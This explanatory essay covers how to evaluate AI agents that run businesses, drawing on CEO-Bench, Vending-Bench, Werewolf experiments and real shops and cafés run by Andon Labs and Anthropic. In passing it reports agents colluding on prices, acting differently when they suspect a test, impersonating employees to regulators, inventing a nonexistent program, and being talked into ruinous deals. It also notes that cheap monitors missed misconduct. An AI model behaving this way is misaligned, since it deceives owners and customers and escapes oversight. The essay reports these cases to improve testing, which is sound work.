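CEO-Bench has produced two very different sets of results. The earlier set is from The Decoder's article, and the table gives each model's best run.

| Model or strategy | Earlier results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based baseline | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
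| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |

All three models beat the baseline at first, and none did later. There doesn't seem to be a published explanation, but the baseline's unchanged result helps narrow down the cause. Its income depends on how customers and the competitor behave, so a general change to the market would almost certainly have changed its result, unless the researchers didn't rerun it. A change to negotiations, market research, discounts or social media wouldn't affect it because it uses none of them, and a new harness wouldn't affect it because it doesn't use a language model.

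Luck may also have played a part. If nothing had changed, each model's new best run would be as likely to beat the old one as to fall short, so all three would fall about one time in eight. The real chance is higher because these models were singled out for their unusually good early results. But a fall as large as GPT-5.5's, from $21.3 million to $33,000, is harder to attribute to luck. Results on the 50-day version changed too. GPT-5.5 originally made a profit, but no model did in the later results. That original profit counts against the idea that 50 days is too short to make one.

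Replaying the earlier runs' recorded actions in the current simulator could settle much of this. If GPT-5.5's old actions still earned $21.3 million, the simulator's rules wouldn't explain the fall, and the harness or luck would be the likely cause. Until then, the two sets of results can't show whether models have got better or worse at running the company. Benchmark maintainers should attach a version number to every score and rerun the baselines with each version.

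The researchers also picked the best of the baseline's 24 versions on the same seed they used to score the models. It would be fairer to pick the version on some seeds and score it on others.

Comparisons between machines and people usually include very few people. MerchantBench had three beginners, which is too few to estimate how a typical merchant would do, and the drone races had one human pilot. CEO-Bench's published results include no human players. An evaluator should report how many people took part, how experienced they were, how long they practised and how much their results varied.

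### One model, two harnesses

Shi and colleagues ran each of their eight models in two harnesses. ReAct lets the model call the shop's tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and a way to save useful skills. On average, final assets were 53.3% higher with Hermes, but the effect ranged from a 4.1% loss for Kimi K2.6 to a 187.8% gain for Qwen3.7-Max. The top-ranked model was GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct and Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes.

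The change in first place is less certain than it looks. Qwen3.7-Max's three runs with Hermes had a standard deviation equal to 55% of their average, so the standard error is about 19,000 yuan, nearly three times the model's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted less often and earned less in Claude Code and Codex, two popular programming tools, than in the researchers' own minimal harness. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had shown the same pattern in the earlier results. The researchers suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, which are meant for software work, caused this.

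A business score therefore measures the model and harness together. Evaluators comparing models should run each in at least two harnesses. A firm that only wants to know whether a product works should test it in the harness the product will use.

### When lying pays

Deception is part of the skill in poker and Werewolf, where the rules allow it and every player expects it. In business, an agent may keep its maximum price secret, but inventing a rival's quote is lying, and agreeing prices with a rival is usually illegal. The evaluator has to decide before the test which of these tactics count as skill.

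The choice can change a ranking. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels and Opus 5.5 refused to. If the two were equally good at buying and stocking, a ranking by profit would probably favour Opus 5 because of the cartels.

E-Commerce Bench reports how well agents avoid dishonest suppliers separately from how much they earn. An evaluator can also report the agent's own dishonesty separately, with one figure for profit and another for how often the agent broke the rules.

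Measuring how much a forbidden tactic earned takes a further experiment. Suppose an agent earns $12,000 when shops can email one another and $9,000 on the same seeds when they can't. Email adds $3,000, but some of that may come from honest trade between the shops. Someone has to read the messages to tell how much comes from fixing prices.

The designer can also make the simulated world respond to dishonesty, for example by including suppliers who check claims and stop dealing with liars. Profit then includes some of the cost of getting caught. But the result depends heavily on the chance of detection, which the designer has to guess. An agent that lies only when it won't get caught would also still score well.

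### What the decisions show

Gao and colleagues' Werewolf experiments show how a convincing result can have an unclear cause. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves. Separate software used events in the game to track how likely each player was to be a werewolf. The researchers ran 200 pairs of games with matching seeds and showed the agents these estimates in one game of each pair.

The side trying to find the werewolves won 20.5% of games without the estimates and 39% with them. The higher win rate alone doesn't establish that better beliefs made the agents reason better. In the logs, their actions matched what the estimates suggested only about 21% of the time. The side trying to find the werewolves also benefited more when only the werewolves saw the estimates than when it saw them itself.

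The agents without estimates used the same prompt with the estimates removed, so they may have played worse because the prompt was awkward. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the cause as unresolved. The logs do show that the witch, a player who can poison someone once, made fewer fatal mistakes when the estimates were available.

The audit also led the researchers to drop the idea of forcing agents to act on the estimates, which gave unreliable results when they tried it. When the evidence doesn't point to anyone in particular, acting on a slight preference can do more harm than good. An action that departs from the estimates isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a werewolf's role involves voting against innocent players.

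Logs are especially useful when scores are too low to be informative. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Replays of every action alongside the model's written reasoning show that the models often understood what an action had just done but drew the wrong general rule from it. They also mistook the game for another one they knew, a separate problem that a developer would need to fix differently.

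An agent may act for reasons it doesn't write down, so its written reasoning is limited evidence of why it acted. An auditor can test an explanation by changing the cause it names. If an agent writes that it lowered its price because a rival did, the auditor can rerun the same situation with the rival's price unchanged and see whether the agent still lowers its own.

### Agents that recognise a test

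Claude Fable 5.2 lost money in Vending-Bench 2 because it treated ordinary events as test questions, so its score partly reflects how it behaves when it suspects a test. Recognizing a test could also raise an agent's score, if the agent remembers how the simulator works or behaves better because it thinks someone is watching.

An evaluator can measure whether signs of a test change an agent's behavior by running two versions of the same markets. One keeps obvious signs, such as a round starting balance and company names from a published benchmark. The other uses new names and the untidy details of a real business. If the agent earns or lies more in one version, the evaluator should not assume that either result predicts how it will behave in use. Searching the logs for words such as "simulation" will catch some cases where the agent recognized the test, but it could also have done so without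 writing it down.

### A test plan for a pricing agent

Suppose a retailer wants a language-model agent to set prices for 200 products over a year while competing with one other shop. The test is whether the agent earns more than a simple pricing rule against rivals it has never faced, without colluding on prices.

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Customers and suppliers | Follow explicit rules; a language model only words their messages |
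| Practice rivals | One keeps its prices fixed, one matches the agent's prices, one undercuts them by 5% |
| Held-out rivals | One answers any price cut with a month of deep discounts; one sells below cost until its cash runs low; one is an agent built on another company's model; one has settings chosen to hurt this particular agent |
| Baselines | Cost plus a fixed percentage; matching the rival but never selling below cost |
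| People | Ten experienced retail managers, each running one market that the agent also runs |
| Seeds | 20 for development and 40 private ones for scoring |
| Ablations | No notes; a second harness; no messages between shops; no rival; obvious signs of a test |

The evaluator chooses the baselines' percentages and the last rival's settings using only the development seeds. The agent and both baselines then play all four held-out rivals on each of the 40 private seeds, which makes 160 runs for the agent.

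For each seed, the evaluator averages the agent's lead over the better baseline across the four rivals. If these averages have a standard deviation of 25% of the baseline's profit, the standard error over 40 seeds is about 4%, and the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 11%. A smaller lead might go unnoticed, so the retailer would need more seeds if a 5% gain mattered.

The agent fails if any of these happens:

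- The 95% interval for its average lead includes zero or lies below it.
- Its average profit against any one held-out rival is more than 10% below the better baseline's.
- It runs out of cash in more than three of the 160 runs.
- It agrees prices with a rival even once, as confirmed by someone who reads the messages.

The ablations determine how much a passing result means. If the agent earns just as much without its notes, the retailer can't claim that it learns from its own records during the year. If its lead over the baselines disappears in the second harness, the claim covers only the first. The agent and the baselines should also run without a rival. If the agent's lead is just as large without one, the test has shown that it prices well, but not that it handles competition well.

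Each ablation could use ten of the private seeds and, if it needs a rival, one held-out rival. Tests this small would reveal only large effects. The five ablations would add 50 runs, and choosing the last rival's settings might take another 50. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench cost $265 in model fees. At that price, the 260 runs would cost about $69,000, not including the managers' pay.

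## How can reliability be confirmed in use, when outcomes come late and opponents adapt?

Suppose the retailer's pricing agent passes that test and goes to work in real shops, where its first 300 decisions all turn out well. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p that makes this chance 5%. For n = 300,

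p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. A quick approximation is 3/n, so getting the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without a failure.

Late outcomes make the record shorter than it looks. If the agent makes 20 decisions a week and each result takes 13 weeks to arrive, after 15 weeks it has made 300 decisions, but only the 40 from the first two weeks have results. With 40 results, the bound is about 7%. Shared causes weaken the record further. If all 300 decisions relied on one supplier that delivered on time, they provide little evidence about what happens when it delivers late.

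### When someone finds the flaw

The bound also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and an opponent can deliberately make them different. Suppose an agent that handles refunds has only one flaw: it pays without checking whenever a message claims that a manager has already approved the refund. Ordinary customers make this claim in about one in 100,000 messages. The agent has a 99.7% chance of handling 300 ordinary messages without a failure, and the resulting bound of 1% is a thousand times its true failure rate on these messages.

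Then a customer discovers the flaw, and the agent fails every time that customer writes. If 5% of the next 2,000 messages come from people who have heard about the flaw, the agent fails 100 times, compared with the 20 that a 1% failure rate would produce. The original calculation was correct for messages like the first 300, but those were sent before anyone knew about the flaw.

Testing the agent with 300 different attacks is better, but if they all fail, the same formula shows only that at most about 1% of such attacks work. At a 1% success rate, someone who tries 100 new attacks has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then repeat it, as the attackers did with KataGo's loops.

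A firm therefore has to keep gathering evidence after launch, and limit the damage while it does.

### Shops and cafés that agents already run

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has put agents in charge of real vending machines, a shop and a café, with people doing the physical work. These trials used only some of the steps described below, but their failures illustrate why the others matter.

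By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents running them had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

The best-known of these agents is Claudius, which ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. After the first phase, Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius for the job. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, added better tools, and made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

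Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles and games, opened on April 1, 2026, run by an agent called Luna. Luna started with $100,000. Five months later it had $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The Stockholm café opened in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the fees for running Mona's language model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

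Some problems in the offices were absent from the simulations. Vending-Bench 2 has dishonest suppliers, but in the offices customers tried to trick the agents, usually several times a day at each location. One of Anthropic's staff convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted on a name for its new "CEO" agent. Claudius then announced that a human employee had been elected CEO. Another employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions to be bought in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

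*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes some more mundane surprises from Andon Labs' own account of the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A simulator could test for the missing stove only if its designers had thought of it.

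### Limit promises as well as spending

The first step is a trial with low stakes and a cap on losses. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes Claudius's original instructions, under which it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. But a limit on cash doesn't stop an agent from promising more than it has. During a "happy hour" promotion, one vending agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own estimate, it had taken orders for goods that would cost $493,345 in return for $40. It later cancelled orders from the promotion. An ordinary shop that did this might face a legal dispute.

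The cap should therefore count everything the agent has committed to, including decisions whose results haven't arrived. If the agent makes 20 decisions a week, each could lose $50, and results take 13 weeks, then $13,000 (20 × 13 × $50) is at risk at any moment, even if the accounts show no loss. The cap should also count the owner's commitments. Luna's budget was $100,000, but Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a total of $270,000.

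Some harms don't appear in financial accounts. In its first two weeks, the café's agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Actions like these need human approval even when they cost little. A human reviewer stopped one vending agent from emailing MIT to ask about licensing its algorithms. Andon Labs also limits the harm its agents can do as employers. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers, but Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026).

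Low stakes can also make an agent look safer than it is, because they attract few serious attackers. If finding a weakness takes $5,000 worth of somebody's time, nobody has a financial reason to look for one in a trial where the agent can lose at most $1,000. Raising that limit to $50,000 creates a reason, so a clean record at one stage is weaker evidence about the next than it seems.

### Make the agent predict its own results

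Final outcomes may be months away, but an agent can also make short-term predictions. A firm can ask it each week how likely next week's sales are to exceed some figure, and score the answers as the results arrive. This tests whether the agent understands the business well enough to notice when a plan is failing.

Predictions have to be specific enough to score. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, Luna reported growing revenue, admitted that some customers came out of curiosity about the AI, and predicted that the business would fail fast unless it was also good at things like pricing and choosing stock. Nobody can score that prediction, because it gives no probability, amount or date. Around that time, the founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 of it. A useful forecast would have been that July's sales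 had a 70% chance of covering the rent, which would get a Brier score of 0.49 if they fell short.

The agent should also have to beat a simple forecast. If one delivery in ten is late, always forecasting a 10% chance of lateness scores 0.09, so the agent's delivery forecasts are useful only if they score lower.

Weekly forecasts can be checked 13 times in a quarter but a quarterly forecast only once, and an agent may be good at weekly forecasts and bad at quarterly ones. An agent can also make its own forecast come true, for example by predicting low sales and then ordering hardly any stock. Finally, no forecast will cover a trick that nobody has thought of yet.

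The results must come from bank and delivery records rather than from what the agent reports. A vending agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts. No such program existed, but when questioned, the agent gave a name and a list of inputs for it.

### Early indicators can improve while the business gets worse

An *early indicator* is something a firm can measure soon, such as waste or first-month sales, that is supposed to predict a later outcome. Mona seems to have followed a bad one. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that in the summer Mona noticed unsold pastries being thrown away and stopped ordering any fresh food. By November the only food left was a packaged chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Waste had fallen, but people who came in for lunch were walking out again.

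Suppose a café buys 14 pastries a day for $1 each, sells ten for $4 each and throws four away. The waste costs $4 a day, but the pastries still make a $26 profit. If five of the ten customers also buy a coffee that earns $3, and wouldn't buy it if the café had no pastries, then dropping pastries to eliminate the waste would cost the café $41 a day.

Early sales were misleading too. The café earned about $4,659 in its first two weeks, which is why PYMNTS used the word "boomed" in its headline. A report on PBS in May put the total since opening at just over $5,700. Curious visitors may have made the opening unusually busy, which would also explain some of Luna's early growth.

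Before relying on an indicator, a firm should check that it predicted the final outcome in past cases. Suppose 40 similar shops opened in earlier years. Of the 20 whose sales rose over the first three months, 15 were profitable a year later, compared with five of the other 20. Rising sales are then a useful sign, but only for shops run like those 40. If an agent raises sales by giving discounts, rising sales no longer predict profit, so the firm also needs to check the indicator on the agent's own results.

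In Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a second agent as its boss, partly to stop it from giving so many discounts. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the business gave money away in other ways. The boss tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of this boss. Profit per sale, after refunds and credits, would have been harder to improve by accident than the number of discounts.

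### Compare it with something

Luna's shop lost $40,000 in five months, but that alone doesn't show that it was badly run. Rent for those months was $37,500, which would account for nearly the whole loss if it came out of the budget, and a human manager would have had to pay it too. The café likewise spent much of its early budget on one-time setup costs. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison with a similar shop or café run by a person, which would help separate the effects of poor decisions from those of a difficult business.

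A retail chain can make such a comparison by assigning the agent to a random half of its shops and leaving the rest with their usual managers or a simple pricing rule. If weekly profit rises from $5,000 to $5,400 in the agent's shops and from $5,000 to $5,600 in the others, the agent's effect is −$200 a week, even though profit rose in its shops.

Competition between shops can distort this comparison. If the agent cuts prices and takes $300 of weekly profit from a nearby comparison shop, its lead over that shop grows by $600 while the chain gains nothing. Comparing whole towns avoids most of this problem, but it leaves fewer independent results.

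The comparison also has to account for human help. "It's almost like I'm running the store," one of Luna's employees told IEEE Spectrum, as quoted by Slashdot. The employee sometimes ignored the agent's instructions when following them would have left the shop floor empty. This probably helped the shop, but the results then reflect the employee's judgement as well as Luna's. A firm should log every correction staff make, and include in the comparison some shops where the same staff work without the agent.

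### Noticing that things have changed

A system can pass every check and then get worse because its customers, its rivals or its own records have changed. One simple alarm adds up shortfalls. Suppose a café expects 20 sales a day and tolerates an average of 18. If x is the number of sales on day t, the running total is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 18 − x),

and the alarm goes off when S reaches 30. If sales drop to 14 a day, the total rises by four a day and the alarm takes about eight days. If they drop to eight, it takes three. When sales really do average 20 and customers arrive independently, a false alarm should come less than once in five years.

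This alarm won't catch a slow decline if somebody keeps resetting the expected figure to match recent sales. It also detects changes only in the measure it tracks. When final results take months, that measure has to be an early indicator, which has all the weaknesses described above.

Agents can drift too, by losing track of their own rules. Luna wrote an attendance policy for the shop's staff but failed to apply it when one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Andon Labs had to ask the agent to look up the policy and consider whether to keep the employee. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. An ordinary program that checked arrival times against the written policy would have flagged the problem within weeks.

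Mona had similar trouble with stock. It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of staff, and on some days it ordered bread too late. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that the agent forgot past orders once they dropped out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

Andon Labs used other language models to watch its vending agents for misconduct. To save money, the company gave these monitors short, overlapping stretches of messages, which often weren't enough to check whether an agent's statement was true. It periodically gave longer records to a stronger model to catch problems that build up slowly, but this check finds problems only after they have done damage.

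### Attack it again after every change

A new model can remove one weakness and introduce another. Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Mona first ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which spent freely, and later on GPT-5.5, which cut back on orders. That change may help explain why the café ended up without pastries. A test based on the first model's mistakes would have checked for too many napkins but not for an empty food counter. A firm should therefore repeat all its tests, including the attacks, whenever it changes the model, instructions or tools, and also when a rival changes its system or a new kind of customer arrives.

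The number of successful attacks means little without the number of attempts. Suppose an agent gives in to 10 of 100 attempts in March and 2 of 20 in June. Failures have dropped by 80%, but the agent is as easy to trick as before. Attempts also fell in Project Vend, where Anthropic admits that the project's finances improved partly because staff got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic later acknowledged that attempts of every kind had slowed down.

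Anthropic brought in reporters at the Wall Street Journal as new attackers and let them test the set-ups from both phases. They talked a vending agent into giving away its entire stock. Claudius did have better weeks in the office, but those weeks were evidence only of how it handled customers who had mostly stopped trying to trick it.

Even fresh attackers may have the wrong motives. Office staff and reporters want a funny story or a free snack, whereas a thief wants something that works quietly for months. Paying testers for each weakness they find, and more for those that are hard to notice, brings their motives closer to a thief's. Andon Labs also acknowledges that constant joking attacks make its offices a less realistic test of ordinary business. A firm needs some trials with attackers and others with normal customers, and should report the results separately.

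### Decide in advance when to stop

Once a trial is under way, its owner can always find a reason to continue, so a budget limits losses only if the owner can't keep adding to it. The café's original budget was a little over $21,000, and less than $5,000 of it was left in May. Ynet later reported that the café spent about $38,000 in its first months and took in $9,000. The budget and revenue together would cover only about $30,000, so either Andon Labs added money or the $38,000 includes costs outside the budget.

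Andon Labs has a good reason to carry on, because it runs these businesses to find out how agents fail. A firm that wants a profit should decide before the trial starts when it will pause the agent or end the trial, and write those rules down. For example, it might pause the agent after any confirmed illegal act or successful attack, and end the trial if sales don't cover the rent in any of the first six months. Luna's shop was losing $8,000 a month. At that rate, its remaining $60,000 would last seven and a half months, but the lease still had more than two years to run after the first five months.

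Expansion also needs a rule. Claudius's business opened in New York and London because Anthropic's staff there wanted machines too, even though the business still couldn't reliably profit from its most popular items.

Checking the results too often can produce a false success. If the agent performs the same as the comparison group, and the firm runs a 5% significance test after each of 20 equal batches of results, there is about a 25% chance that at least one test will show a difference. Running five planned tests at the 1% level instead keeps that chance below 5%. The firm should be able to pause the agent for safety without waiting for a planned test.

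A rival who learns the stopping rule can exploit it. If the agent shuts down after losing $20,000, a competitor with more cash may sell below cost until it does, then raise prices again. Keeping the exact threshold private helps, as does having a simple pricing rule take over when the agent stops, so that the rival still faces competition.
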